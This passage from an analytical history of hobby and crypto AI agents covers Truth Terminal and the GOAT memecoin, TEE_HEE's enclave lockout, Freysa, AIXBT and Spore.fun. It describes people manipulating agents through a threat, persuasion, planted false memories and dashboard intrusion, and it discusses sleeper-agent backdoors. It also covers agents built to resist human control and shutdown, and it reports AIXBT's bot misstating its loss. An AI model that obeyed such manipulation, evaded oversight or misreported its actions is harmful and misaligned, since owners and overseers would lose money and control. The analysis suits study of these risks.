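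On 20 October, a Truth Terminal post about meditating monks included the misspelling "grouops". Many followers took this as proof that a person was typing, and some of them sold their GOAT tokens. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* quotes Ayrey's explanation that the bot's spelling "gets worse the longer it reads twitter" because it starts to imitate what it has seen. This is plausible, because a model trained on careless chat and then shown hundreds of careless posts will sometimes misspell words. The typo was therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the post, though correct spelling wouldn't have ruled that out.

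### Who chose the posts?

Ayrey's statements, and reports from people who looked closely, describe Truth Terminal as only partly independent. Horowitz and Andreessen, however, said it generated its content "independently", and IQ.wiki went further, claiming that it ran its account without human involvement.

| Source | What Ayrey did or didn't do |
| --- | --- |
| The Defiant | Says the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he doesn't "inject messaging into its prompting" |
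| Blockworks | Approved the posts, which the AI wrote |
| Ettinger | Held the account's log-ins, says he didn't post, deleted two posts, watched in real time |
| Agnew | Selected branches of the output and navigated among them |
| Pirate Wires | Mentioned "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet" |

Some reports add that he decided which users the bot could answer.

Most of these statements are compatible, because writing a post is different from choosing it. A language model can produce many continuations of the same text, since its program picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities. Each continuation is a branch, which can have branches of its own. Ayrey told Agnew that he would "select branches", find the important parts, generate more text from there and work his way towards something new. If he then approved one of the results for posting, he had chosen it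 over the alternatives, though the model had written every word.

His oversight probably varied. The two posts he said he deleted both contained the goatse image. He would presumably have blocked them if he had approved every post in advance, so at least some posts seem to have gone out unchecked. The bot also posted far too much for anyone to comfortably steer branch by branch. After cryptocurrency promoters besieged it, he added a filter that reduced its dealings with them. None of these accounts gives the share of output he rejected, which would best show how much he contributed.

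Ayrey's claim not to inject messaging is harder to assess. The published prompt is consistent with it, since it directs the model back to Twitter but doesn't tell it what to promote. Yet Ayrey could influence the bot by talking to it in public. When he told it in October that traders had made a goatse coin, it replied with an endorsement. Blockworks' writer suspected that Ayrey had nudged it towards Andreessen, since hundreds of other people were trying to get its attention, but called this only a "best guess". Andreessen followed the account early and wrote to it himself, so the bot could have responded to him without a nudge.

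### How choosing makes a model look better

Selection can make an unreliable model look reliable. Suppose that a model has a 70% chance of writing a good reply, and that one bad reply ruins a conversation. The chance of ten good replies in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Now suppose that a person sees four possible replies at each point and continues from a good one whenever there is one. With *p* as the chance that a single reply is good, *k* as the number of options and *n* as the number of replies, the chance of a good conversation is:

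P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ

With the numbers above, the chance of at least one good option at each point is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99.2%, and the chance of having one at ten points in a row is about 92%. The model is the same, but the person choosing has removed most of the errors that would have carried over into later replies. AutoGPT needed this filtering and didn't have it when it ran on its own.

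Choosing among a model's replies works only if the person can recognise a good one, and Ayrey clearly could tell what would be funny or unsettling on X. Selection also can't produce anything the model would never write. Truth Terminal's best posts are therefore good evidence that a fine-tuned Llama could write original jokes in a consistent voice, but much weaker evidence that it could have run a popular account by itself, because readers didn't see what Ayrey discarded.

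He made similar choices at every earlier stage, when he picked the goatse conversation out of the Backrooms and decided to write a paper about it. The audience then shared the posts it liked. By the time someone saw a screenshot of a brilliant Truth Terminal post, people had already selected it several times.

Ayrey told Agnew he was unsure whether the agent was the model, the ideas in it that other people had spread, or the bot as he operated it. Ettinger quotes a skeptic who wrote that the AI "was coached into saying dumb shit" and that unrelated people then made memes of it. The AI was coached, but this account gives the model too little credit, since no one has shown that Ayrey dictated the jokes.

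### Was it a sleeper agent?

According to the forum reconstruction, Truth Terminal was also a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Researchers at Anthropic had deliberately built such models, including one that wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

The evidence for the claim is the order of Truth Terminal's early posts. In the reconstruction, the posts from 17 June to 4 July are ordinary thoughts and jokes, with no mention of goats, 4chan or goatse. On 5 July the bot said it was switching its main source of information from X to 4chan's paranormal board, and that night it first mentioned goats and excrement. Early on 8 July a user asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts". About three hours later it replied with its first reference to goatse, and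 it kept returning to the subject. On this reading, something to do with 4chan triggered an obsession that was already latent in the bot.

The bot's training text is a simpler explanation. Ayrey had trained the model on a paper about the Goatse Gospel and on conversations that probably included similar material, so goatse was always a likely subject. Its absence from the early posts could have been chance. If one post in 100 mentioned goatse at random, the account would have a 37% chance of going 100 posts without a mention. A question about shitposts would make the subject more likely. Once the bot had brought it up, its own posts and its followers' replies went back into its context window and made further mentions even more likely. Ayrey could also have contributed by approving more of these posts when people enjoyed them.

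The obsession seems to have been active from the start. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the model had "a penchant for the goatse gospels" when he first turned it on, before he gave it an X account. He was recalling this months later, and either he or Pirate Wires got the month of the launch wrong, but his recollection fits what he had put in the training text.

Someone with access to the model could test the two explanations by running it many times from the same starting prompt, with and without the mention of 4chan. A true sleeper agent would mention goatse often with that trigger and rarely without it. The reconstruction followed a single public account while the news, the audience, the model's memory and Ayrey's choices were all changing together. Its evidence supports a more ordinary warning about fine-tuned models, since eighteen days of harmless posts were too small a sample to show what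 this one would write about for the following months.

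## Where did Truth Terminal's money come from?

Truth Terminal's wealth came from gifts. Marc Andreessen sent it bitcoin in July 2024, and from October strangers sent it hundreds of different memecoins, often in the hope of a mention. The bot had no command for moving money. Lazar points out that it could act only through Ayrey, so the many people who tried to trick it into sending them its funds could not have succeeded.

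### Andreessen's grant

The bot posted in July that Andreessen was talking to it about buying it and setting it free, Ettinger reports. Andreessen asked whether a grant would do instead, and the bot replied with a list of needs. The first was "a cpu to call my own", because its existing set-up cost about $60 a month, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024). It also asked for money for fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security "in case I get locked up", and a stipend for its creator. Ayrey said that month that he approved the bot's posts before publication. If he approved this one, he let through a request for money for himself, though he didn't necessarily write it.

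Andreessen sent 0.86643115 bitcoin, worth $50,000, to a wallet that Ayrey controlled. Most of it soon moved through a series of other wallets. Ettinger could not tell whether Truth Terminal had any connection to the first wallet.

Nobody has shown that the bot or Ayrey traded with Andreessen's grant, so there is no evidence that the later fortune grew out of it. But the grant made the bot famous, and traders later promoted GOAT as the first token with both venture capital backing and an AI's endorsement. The claim of venture capital backing was misleading, because Andreessen gave the money to the bot three months before the coin existed.

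Traders also got the idea of a coin from the negotiation. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that the bot pitched Andreessen a token that people could buy only if they had engaged with the bot enough. Users promptly began "farming" conversations with it, presumably to qualify, but had lost interest by October.

### A coin made from a post

On 10 October the bot posted about a new species of goatse called Goatseus Maximus and promised to keep writing about it "until I manifest it into existence". Just over three hours later, it endorsed a cryptocurrency of that name.

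| Time after the post | What happened | Who acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 66 minutes | Someone creates the GOAT coin, and an X user links it to the bot | Unknown creator; a trader |
| 3 hours 5 minutes | Ayrey publicly asks the bot whether it endorses the coin and would buy some | Ayrey |
| 3 hours 17 minutes | The bot answers that it does | The model, perhaps with Ayrey's approval |

The coin's creator used Pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a coin on Solana, a public ledger popular with memecoin traders. CoinDesk puts the cost at under $2. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* identifies the creator only by a username, @EZX7c1. Ayrey said he wasn't involved. Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled plans in August to do something similar. That makes suspicion of him understandable, but it isn't evidence that he made this coin.

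The endorsement read, in part, "It's a funny meme that has people excited." Squiffs says that traders who already owned GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it. Their posts almost certainly went into the bot's context window, although CoinDesk describes the bot as absorbing them into its training data. Ayrey could not have retrained a 70-billion-parameter model in the 12 minutes between his question and the answer.

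An X user also asked the bot for a Solana address where people could send tokens, and it replied with one. A model can't open a wallet by writing posts, so Ayrey had presumably set up the wallet and shown the model its address. People sent it about 1.93 million GOAT. On 20 October the price reached $0.52, which made the tokens worth just over $1 million, and Truth Terminal became known as the first AI millionaire.

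### A billion dollars that nobody could withdraw

GOAT started with a market capitalisation of about $4,000, according to Squiffs, and passed $150 million within a week. The price peaked at $1.36 on 17 November, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*. With almost exactly a billion tokens in existence, the coin's market capitalisation was then about $1.36 billion. *Ew*, a Fortune article about the memecoin boom, reported that it had fallen to $510 million by 19 December (McGrath, 2024). On 25 September 2026 it was $19.49 million, more than 98% below its peak, according to *Goatseus Maximus 1-Day Volume Reaches $3.04 Million (GOAT)* (Walen, 2026).

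Market capitalisation is the latest price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens in circulation:

market capitalisation = price × supply

Nobody needs to have paid that amount. If a coin has a billion tokens and one person buys a single token for 15 cents, the coin's market capitalisation is $150 million, because the other 999,999,999 tokens are valued at the same price, whether or not anyone would buy them.

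Selling a large holding also lowers the price. Many memecoins trade through a pool, a program that holds a stock of the token and a stock of money and swaps one for the other. In the commonest design, a trade must leave the number of tokens in the pool (*x*) multiplied by the amount of money in it (*y*) unchanged. Ignoring fees, someone who sells *s* tokens to the pool receives:

money received = y × s / (x + s)

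Suppose a coin has a billion tokens, and the pool holds 100 million of them and $1 million. The price is one cent, so the coin's market capitalisation is $10 million. Someone who owns another 100 million tokens has $1 million on paper. If they sell them all, they receive $1 million × 100 / 200, or $500,000. The pool now has 200 million tokens and $500,000, so the price falls to a quarter of a cent and the market capitalisation to $2.5 million. If every owner outside the pool had sold instead, they would have received a total of $900,000 for their 900 million tokens, far less than the coin's $10 million market capitalisation.

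The same limit applies on ordinary exchanges, where GOAT also trades and the money comes from buyers' offers. In April 2026, CoinMarketCap listed GOAT's liquidity, roughly the amount available in its trading pools, at about $1.4 million, or 7.64% of its market capitalisation.

A small holder can do better. Truth Terminal's 1.93 million tokens were about 0.2% of the supply, and Lazar thought in October 2024 that the bot could probably sell them for a good part of their paper value without moving the price much. This seems right for that month, when hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of GOAT traded daily.

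### The theft of Ayrey's account

On 29 October 2024 a thief took over Ayrey's own X account and used it to promote a token named after Infinite Backrooms. The thief had bought 124.6 million of about one billion tokens for $38,400. When the token's market capitalisation peaked at $25 million, the stake was worth about $3.1 million on paper, but the thief sold it for about $602,500.

| | Whole stake | Price per token |
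| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought for | $38,400 | 0.03 cents |
| Paper value at the peak | $3.1 million | 2.5 cents |
| Sold for | $602,500 | 0.48 cents |

The thief made about $564,000, nearly 15 times the original outlay but only 19% of the stake's apparent value. Bad timing may explain some of the difference, since the thief probably did not sell everything at the exact peak. But the thief held one-eighth of all the tokens, which was too many to sell near the top price whatever the timing. The money came from people who bought the coin after seeing it on Ayrey's account.

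Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the hacker was a man in Australia who gambled the proceeds away in online casinos. To make this money, the hacker needed only an account that traders associated with the bot, not the bot itself or its wallet.

### Strangers' tokens as advertising

Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reported that the bot's wallet held more than $500,000 by mid-October. It says AI companies attract too much attention and too little income, whereas memecoins "turn attention into money". People sent tokens to Truth Terminal because the attention was worth more to them than the tokens.

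Anyone can look up a wallet on Solana's public ledger, and after GOAT's success many traders were watching Truth Terminal's. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* (2024) compares the wallet to a billboard. A person who wanted to promote a new coin could send some to the bot, at almost no cost, and the coin's name would appear beside GOAT's. A mention from the bot would promote the coin further. Within two weeks the wallet contained more than 300 kinds of token, most with no real value.

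Fans searching the logs of the old Backrooms conversations found a passage about a memecoin called SCOOP. In it, a speaker named Tim wanted to keep half the supply and use the money for projects including a film about goatse. Somebody created the coin and sent half the supply to Truth Terminal. These tokens were briefly worth over $7 million on paper, more than the bot's GOAT, and fell to $4.4 million the same day. Trying to sell so much of the supply would have destroyed most of that value.

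The most successful coin after GOAT was Fartcoin, which an unidentified person created from an AI chatbot's idea. Pirate Wires traces the idea to Truth Terminal's posts. Fartcoin's promoters sent large amounts to the wallet. Its market capitalisation reached $2.4 billion in January 2025, well above GOAT's peak. McGrath quotes a holder who said it succeeded early on because it was the easiest AI token for ordinary people to understand.

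### Posts that moved prices

The misspelling of "groups" on 20 October, which many followers took as proof that a human was writing the posts, immediately drove down the price of GOAT. The Defiant reports that it fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21, erasing more than $150 million in market capitalisation. The loss was probably about twice that, since a fall from $0.52 to $0.21 on a billion tokens comes to $310 million. The price had recovered to $0.39 by the time The Defiant's article came out.

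The next day the bot briefly endorsed a coin called Russell, which rose 30% within hours. Memecoins often move this much without an endorsement, so the bot may not have caused the whole rise.

On another occasion, the bot posted about a token after a user threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. The threat could work without the model being afraid, because threatened characters often give in in the stories and chats that language models learn from, which made a compliant post a likely continuation. The incident showed promoters that they could get publicity from the bot without paying or offering it a coin.

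Promoters' messages soon dominated the text the model read before writing. Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation he looked at promoted a coin. He usually steered the bot by choosing among branches, but that couldn't help much when they were all advertisements. He had to change what the bot read, and eventually built the filter that reduced its exchanges about cryptocurrency. This also means that he could have cut the bot off from coin promoters earlier than he did.

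### Who owns the fortune?

After the price fell in October, Ayrey disclosed that he personally held 1.25 million GOAT, then worth $490,000, and hadn't traded any of it. Some accounts mistakenly give this figure as the bot's holding, which was larger. Ayrey also said that he controlled the bot's wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. He said he wouldn't sell any GOAT until he had released a roadmap, a research paper and an artist's statement about the project.

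Ayrey told his followers that he kept his holding low "to prevent my own incentives getting overly captured by greed". He held about an eighth of one percent of the supply, but at the November peak this was worth $1.7 million on paper. He was approving or filtering the posts of a bot whose endorsements could change his wealth. His promise not to sell reduced this conflict of interest but did not remove it. He also told Agnew that many people were making a lot of money from the output of what was "basically — a baby".

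By January 2025 the wallet contained more than 500 memecoins with a paper value of $43 million, according to *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (Vasileva, 2025). More than half of that value came from 90,000 tokens of a single coin, BORI. Vasileva warned that selling the donated tokens would effectively kill the projects behind them. Lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill based on prices he could never get.

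That month Ayrey set up a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. According to ChainCatcher's summary of his announcement, *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, the foundation would protect the project from outside interference, give it legal and technical support, and pay for staff, grants and computing equipment. Ayrey called the structure a short-term solution and said he eventually wanted to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. He also planned a council to oversee it.

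The project's finance committee had already discussed with Ayrey how to sell some tokens without crashing their prices. On 21 January they sold about 15 million Fartcoin privately to an anonymous buyer. The tokens would have been worth almost $22 million at the price two days later of $1.45, but neither ChainCatcher nor Vasileva gives the sale price. The buyer agreed not to resell in a way that would disrupt the market. In *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*, Jakobson quotes Ayrey's condition that the tokens be "held responsibly".

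The foundation kept some of its tokens. Vasileva says the bot's new address still held more than 5.1 *billion* Fartcoin, worth $7.41 million, but "billion" must be a mistake for "million", since $7.41 million would buy only about 5.1 million tokens at $1.45 each. The foundation spent some of the proceeds on more GOAT, which it planned to keep for the long term. By then it held about 0.5% of the GOAT supply, or five million tokens. If it still had them on 25 September 2026, they were worth about $97,000 on paper. Ayrey's 1.25 million would have been worth about $24,000.

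Pirate Wires reports that the foundation lets the AI enter into contracts "with the help of human custodians", and calls this a step towards legal personhood. Legal personhood is the ability to own property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits in one's own name. Companies and foundations already have it, and people act for them. The legal person that owns the tokens is presumably the foundation. The custodians sign the contracts, though they may choose to consult the model.

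A court would probably struggle to determine what the model itself wanted. According to Pirate Wires, the model repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. If the custodians had treated its output as binding instructions, Ayrey could have collected the fortune, and so could anyone else who found the right words, as the user with the microwave had shown on a smaller scale. Lazar thought the legal questions would become harder if agents supported themselves for years on their own resources, and asked whether people should then be able to sue one for defamation. In 2024, he wrote, the law and ordinary morality treated an agent as software operated by whoever deployed it.

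### Did an AI manipulate the market?

CoinDesk gave two incompatible answers in the same article. It wrote in the headline that traders had "baited" the bot into promoting a memecoin, but in the opening that the bot had persuaded people to pour millions into a token "it was trained to endorse". The bot's training actually ended months before the coin existed, but many people shared the view that the bot had influenced the people buying it. The forum reconstruction that called Truth Terminal a sleeper agent also concluded that AI could manipulate markets. Ettinger quotes a widely read post saying that the bot had "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million.

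Market manipulation normally means deliberately misleading other traders about an asset's price or the demand for it. By this definition, the case against the bot is weak, because it openly endorsed a joke coin after the coin's maker asked it to comment, and it had no way to buy or sell. The looser claim that its posts changed prices is much easier to defend. According to CoinDesk, GOAT's market capitalisation was just over $1.8 million before the bot began posting about it on 11 October and $300 million the following Wednesday.

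But speculators had already gathered around the coin and driven up its value before the model wrote about it. Going by Squiffs's starting figure of $4,000, the coin's value rose about 450-fold in its first few hours, before the endorsement, and then about another 83-fold to reach $150 million. Early buyers may have been betting that the bot would endorse a coin named after its own post, so the first rise may not have been independent of the bot.

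The peak had other causes too. It came 12 days after Donald Trump's election victory, which traders expected to bring friendlier regulation. McGrath reports that memecoins had gained $41 billion since election day, even after a sell-off in December. Truth Terminal can't have caused most of that rise, and some of GOAT's November gains probably had little to do with its posts.

The skeptic Ettinger quotes thought the AI hadn't planned or manipulated anything. The theft supports this view, since someone with Ayrey's password produced a $25 million coin in a day without the model's help. The wallet's contents also support it, since hundreds of promoters sent tokens and most stayed worthless. This suggests that a connection with the bot couldn't create demand unless traders also took up the coin.

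The model was slightly more than a prop. It wrote the phrase that gave GOAT its name, and the reaction to a single misspelled word shows how much buyers cared whether it had really written it. Many of them were paying for a coin endorsed by an independent AI, so the price depended on their belief in the bot's autonomy, and everyone who held GOAT had a reason to encourage that belief.

Lazar thought GOAT rose partly because Truth Terminal, another AI account called Fi and swarms of simpler bots triggered one another. The simpler bots were already searching X for popular memes and advertising coins based on them. He expected later agents to trade real shares, and warned of more "flash crashes", in which automated trading makes prices collapse within minutes. This could happen without any of the programs intending harm. He opposed a ban, partly because it would be hard to enforce, and hoped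 that small, odd episodes like this would help people find the weak points in their institutions before more capable agents did.

How far the lesson applies to other markets depends on their size. In a pool like the one described above, a purchase of *d* dollars multiplies the price by (1 + *d*/*y*)², where *y* is the money already in the pool. If a bot's post leads its followers to spend $100,000 in a pool with $1 million, the price rises by 21%. With $1 billion in the pool, the same purchases raise it by 0.02%. Shares in large companies don't trade in such pools, but their markets also have far more money available to trade against than a new memecoin's does. To move their prices, an agent would need a much larger following or a great deal of its own money.

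## Did any later hobby agent run without a person able to step in?

No publicly described hobby agent seems to have run entirely without a person able to step in. The closest was TEE_HEE, a bot launched in October 2024. Its builders locked themselves out of its X account for seven days, but they could still have unplugged the computer it ran on. Truth Terminal never came close, because Ayrey held its passwords and wallet. Some academic accounts describe it differently. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), for example, calls it a chatbot that "independently manages" its Twitter account and wallet, which is wrong about the wallet and doubtful about the account.

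"Autonomous" can mean three things, and an agent can be autonomous in any one sense without the others. It may act without waiting for human approval, as AutoGPT did in continuous mode. It may have sole control of its accounts, so no person has the passwords and keys to post or spend in its place. Or it may earn enough to pay for its computer and its model after its backers stop paying.

### Locking the builders out

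Professionals built TEE_HEE. They came from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport/Flashbots, a group that works on Ethereum, a public ledger like Solana. One of them, karan4d, had written the prompt that Ayrey used in Infinite Backrooms.

In the announcement, *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, Nous Research used Truth Terminal as an example of the problem. Followers couldn't check whether its operator was faithfully relaying the model's words, since anyone with the password could also write or delete posts. A promise not to interfere wouldn't solve this, because a person can't choose to forget a password. The builders therefore arranged never to see the final passwords.

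They ran the bot in a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (the TEE in its name). This is a protected area of a computer whose hardware prevents even the machine's owner from reading or changing the program inside while it runs. The handover had four steps:

1. The program generated the private key for an Ethereum wallet inside the enclave and never sent it out.
2. The builders supplied the login for an email account with no recovery options, and the program changed the password to one it had generated.
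3. The program logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the account to the email address. It then removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
4. The program obtained an access token, a pass that lets software post without using the password, and began posting every 30 minutes.

Anyone who controlled the email account could have reset the password on X. After seven days, or about 336 posts at that rate, the program would print the account's credentials in a log. A person could then recover the account or hand it to another AI.

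### What outsiders could check

The enclave's hardware can issue a remote attestation, a signed statement of what is running inside. The statement contains hashes, short codes calculated from files. Changing one character in a file produces a completely different hash. To check TEE_HEE, an outsider confirms that the signature traces back to Intel, which made the hardware, and compares the hashes with those of the published software. The statement also includes the name of the X account, and the program generated the statement immediately after changing the password. If everything matches, the published program took over that account on genuine hardware. Anyone who can read code can then check whether the program has a way to reveal the password early.

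Reproducing the measurement was harder in practice than the announcement implied. Nous Research wrote that anybody could do it by downloading the public code. But Phala, the company behind the enclave software, acknowledged in *truth of AI Agent* that people couldn't yet rebuild the underlying system exactly from its source and had to inspect the finished version for back doors instead. The builders also didn't publish all the code until about four hours after the bot started.

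By then a stranger had created a memecoin called TEE, 34 minutes after the announcement. It reached a paper value of $45 million. Phala says this happened at noon on launch day, which must be wrong because the coin didn't exist yet. Phala argued that the attestation made it easy to verify that the bot had no link to the coin. The attestation could show that the published program had no function for issuing a coin, but not who owned TEE, because the builders' personal wallets were outside the enclave. Nothing suggests that any of the builders were involved.

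An attestation shows who cannot interfere with an agent, but not that the agent is capable or its code safe, because an enclave protects a badly written program from interference just as well as a good one. If TEE_HEE had started posting something harmful on its second day, its builders could only have stopped the machine. They could not have corrected the agent or deleted the post.

### What TEE_HEE still needed from people

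The language model ran outside the enclave. The program sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and Nous Research said it was trusting OpenRouter to run them faithfully. Someone in control of that service could in principle have replaced the model's answers with their own without changing the attestation.

TEE_HEE also ran on one machine, so its builders could, as they admitted, "simply pull the power plug". X could suspend the account, as it had suspended ChaosGPT's. Somebody had to pay for the computer and the model. The bot's wallet could receive money, but the announcement describes no way for it to earn any. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a paper on cryptographic identity for agents, describes a narrower guarantee than the slogans did, which is that no developer could act as the agent during the run.

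Hu and colleagues found similar dependencies when they interviewed 13 people who had experience with such agents. One said that the models and the platforms where agents interact remain centralised. Another said that "most agents (will) collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". A developer who described an agent "entirely in TEE", with no human access to its email or Twitter, also described a system for authorising updates. Depending on the settings, one keyholder, several keyholders or a vote could approve a change. If one keyholder was enough, that person could rewrite the agent, so it would stay independent only as long as they chose not to.

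### Agents that could spend money

TEE_HEE mostly posted. Freysa, a public game that began on 22 November 2024, gave a model the power to pay out a prize fund but instructed it never to do so. Players paid to send the model messages, and anyone who talked it into releasing the money would keep it. Willison writes in *0xfreysa/agent* that the fee had risen to $444.36 a message by the time somebody won, and that the game's code and prompt were open to inspection throughout.

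The winner was one of 195 players, who sent 482 messages in total. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* valued the prize at about $47,000, and Willison valued it at about $45,000. A change in the price of Ethereum's currency, ether, may explain the difference. The OECD's incident record, *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), classes the payment as unauthorised and as harm to property, which is odd because players had paid to compete for the prize.

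No person approved the payment, so Freysa was independent in that sense. Published code alone is not enough to determine whether anyone else could have moved the money, because it doesn't show who has copies of a key.

Freysa resisted 481 of 482 messages, or 99.8%, but an agent guarding a fund against unlimited attempts needs to resist a much higher share. If each message had a 1-in-500 chance of succeeding, the fund would have a 38% chance of surviving 482 messages and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 5,000. In practice, each message's chance of succeeding probably rose over time as players learned what didn't work.

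Other people could use ElizaOS, a free framework from a group called ai16z, to give their own agents a wallet. The group's name is a play on a16z, the nickname of Andreessen's venture firm. ElizaOS supplies the scaffold, including a memory, connections to X and the chat service Discord, and add-ons for handling cryptocurrency. Its users could run an agent inside an enclave or on an ordinary server. ai16z was an investment fund and hardly a hobby project, but hobbyists could use its software. Hu and colleagues describe the fund as "fully managed" by an agent, but they also mention recommendations from its members, so people supplied at least some of the judgment.

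*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) calls TEE_HEE the first full use of ElizaOS inside an enclave. This is probably a mistake, because Nous Research's account doesn't mention ElizaOS, and in Phala's timeline the creator of ai16z reposts the idea several hours after TEE_HEE's launch.

### False memories

ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the language model, which can only request transfers. This protects the keys from theft but doesn't stop the agent from misusing them. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* that outsiders could still get the model to request the wrong transfer. In one demonstration, their own test agent sent 0.001 ether, worth a couple of dollars, to someone who had no right to it.

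A warning in the prompt was enough to prevent that simple case, but it did not work reliably when someone had planted false information in the agent's stored memory. An agent treats its memory as a record of what has happened, and ElizaOS shared that memory between platforms, so one person's false entry could later affect another person's payment. Patlan and colleagues built a test with more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks and 500 attack cases. Fine-tuning the model to resist manipulation worked considerably better than warnings, and the model remained useful on single-step tasks. Their results don't show how often such attacks succeed against agents in public use, whose operators may limit how much the agents can spend.

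An enclave does not protect an agent from false information in its memory. The hardware would run the published program as written, but the program would use the false information and send the money to the wrong person. If the builders had also locked themselves out, nobody could correct the memory.

### The loss at AIXBT

AIXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether on 18 March 2025. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) values the loss at $100,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* puts it at about $106,200. AIXBT's makers built it on Virtuals Protocol, a toolkit for creating agents with their own tokens. A team ran it and its token traded publicly, so it was a business rather than one person's experiment.

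Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the bot's account said it "got baited" into sending the money, while its maintainer, known as rxbt, denied that anyone had tricked the agent and blamed unauthorised access to the team's dashboard. The bot's explanation is unreliable, since it also wrongly gave the loss as 30 ether. The maintainer had reason to defend the agent, because the token's price depended on confidence in it and fell by more than 21% that day. But the two explanations are largely compatible. An intruder seems to have got into the controls that people used to direct the bot, which then carried out the intruder's instructions.

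If so, the episode is better evidence about who controlled the agent than about how easily language models can be tricked. A fully independent agent would have had no dashboard through which a person could direct its replies. AIXBT's team responded by pausing the dashboard, replacing servers and moving the keys, which only people with control of the system could have done.

### Could an agent pay its own way?

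*Self-Sovereign Agent* gives this a definite test. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, count an agent as self-funding when, over some period:

expected income ≥ model use + tools + computer rental + transaction fees + failed attempts

This is the second of their four levels. Agents at the first level rely on a sponsor for money and accounts. Those at the third can also copy themselves to new computers faster than anyone shuts the copies down, and those at the fourth can rewrite their own strategies and code as conditions change.

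The most ambitious attempt was Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and his team at Phala launched on 25 December 2024. Each agent ran on ElizaOS inside an enclave, issued its own memecoin, and was supposed to use the proceeds to pay Phala for computing. An agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings if its coin's total value reached $500,000, and it shut down if the coin stayed below that value for long enough. The project's rules allowed only AIs to create AIs, and people were supposed to take part only as traders, voters and an audience.

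Hu and Rong traced 13 offspring over four generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. It had sent 17,214 posts between January and April, 94.5% of them replies to other accounts.

People intervened repeatedly. Automated traders bought up the offspring's new coins the moment they appeared, which drove away ordinary buyers, so the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice. Hu and Rong compare this to an evolutionary arms race, but the developers themselves wrote the changes that kept the agents going. They also had a kill switch. When two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, gave opposite answers to a proposal to let people help design their offspring, Tong turned the answers into policy with a memo setting different rules for each line.

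Spore.fun's agents may have covered their computing costs for a while. Hu and Rong report that the self-funding worked as designed, but they don't compare income with expenses. The money came from people speculating on memecoins, not from steady sales of something useful, and the company the agents paid for computing had also built the experiment. Project announcements could also describe features that weren't finished. In November 2024, the announcement of *TEE.CEO*, a smaller project by some of the same people, said that the agent "lives and dies by her compute credits", but a note at the end said that compute credits were still under development.

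Outside memecoins, Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also report that some other systems cost about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous work. An agent with both those earnings and that running cost would keep about $32 a week before other expenses, but one good week doesn't show that an agent can support itself. In a 2025 test of complete freelance projects, even leading agents succeeded only about 2.5% of the time. Models have improved considerably since, and people have tried using the personal agents of 2026 for trading and freelance work. Qu and colleagues expect self-supporting agents soon, though in April 2026 they found only limited evidence that any agent could sustain itself for long.

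There seems to be no reliable count of tokenised agents that did anything beyond posting. Hu and colleagues put the combined market value of all such agents' tokens at $10 billion in December 2024, while Patlan and colleagues report that ElizaOS bots managed just over $25 million. The second figure covers only one framework, but the gap suggests that traders were mostly valuing the idea of autonomous agents rather than anything the agents controlled. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) places self-sustaining tokenised agents among its emptiest categories and finds most activity in systems that assist people.

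### How much independence did they achieve?

| Agent | Acted without approval | Sole custody | Supported itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth Terminal | Sometimes, for posts | No | No, it received gifts that people managed |
| TEE_HEE | Yes | Yes, for seven days | No |
| Freysa | Yes, including the payment | Not shown | Not shown |
| AIXBT | Apparently, for some posts and payments | No | Not shown |
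| Spore.fun's original agent | Yes, for posts | Partly, as developers could stop it | Possibly, from memecoin traders |

AutoGPT's users removed human approval with one setting in 2023. Giving an agent sole control of its accounts was harder, requiring specialised hardware and a team that understood it. In the clearest example, TEE_HEE, the builders chose to have that control released after seven days. They published their code and invited others to try it. Someone who copied the code could remove the time limit, but the copy would still need a computer, a model and an account that other people could shut off. The evidence that any agent supported itself is much weaker. None of the agents that went furthest toward independence was the work of a lone amateur.

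## Did the capability come from the builder or from the model?

Every result in this history needed both a language model and a scaffold. GPT-4 could not have saved a file without a scaffold such as AutoGPT, which could only have printed error messages without a model. Nobody can therefore attribute a fixed percentage of a result to the builder, but researchers can swap one part, keep the other, and see how much the result changes.

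### The same model in different scaffolds

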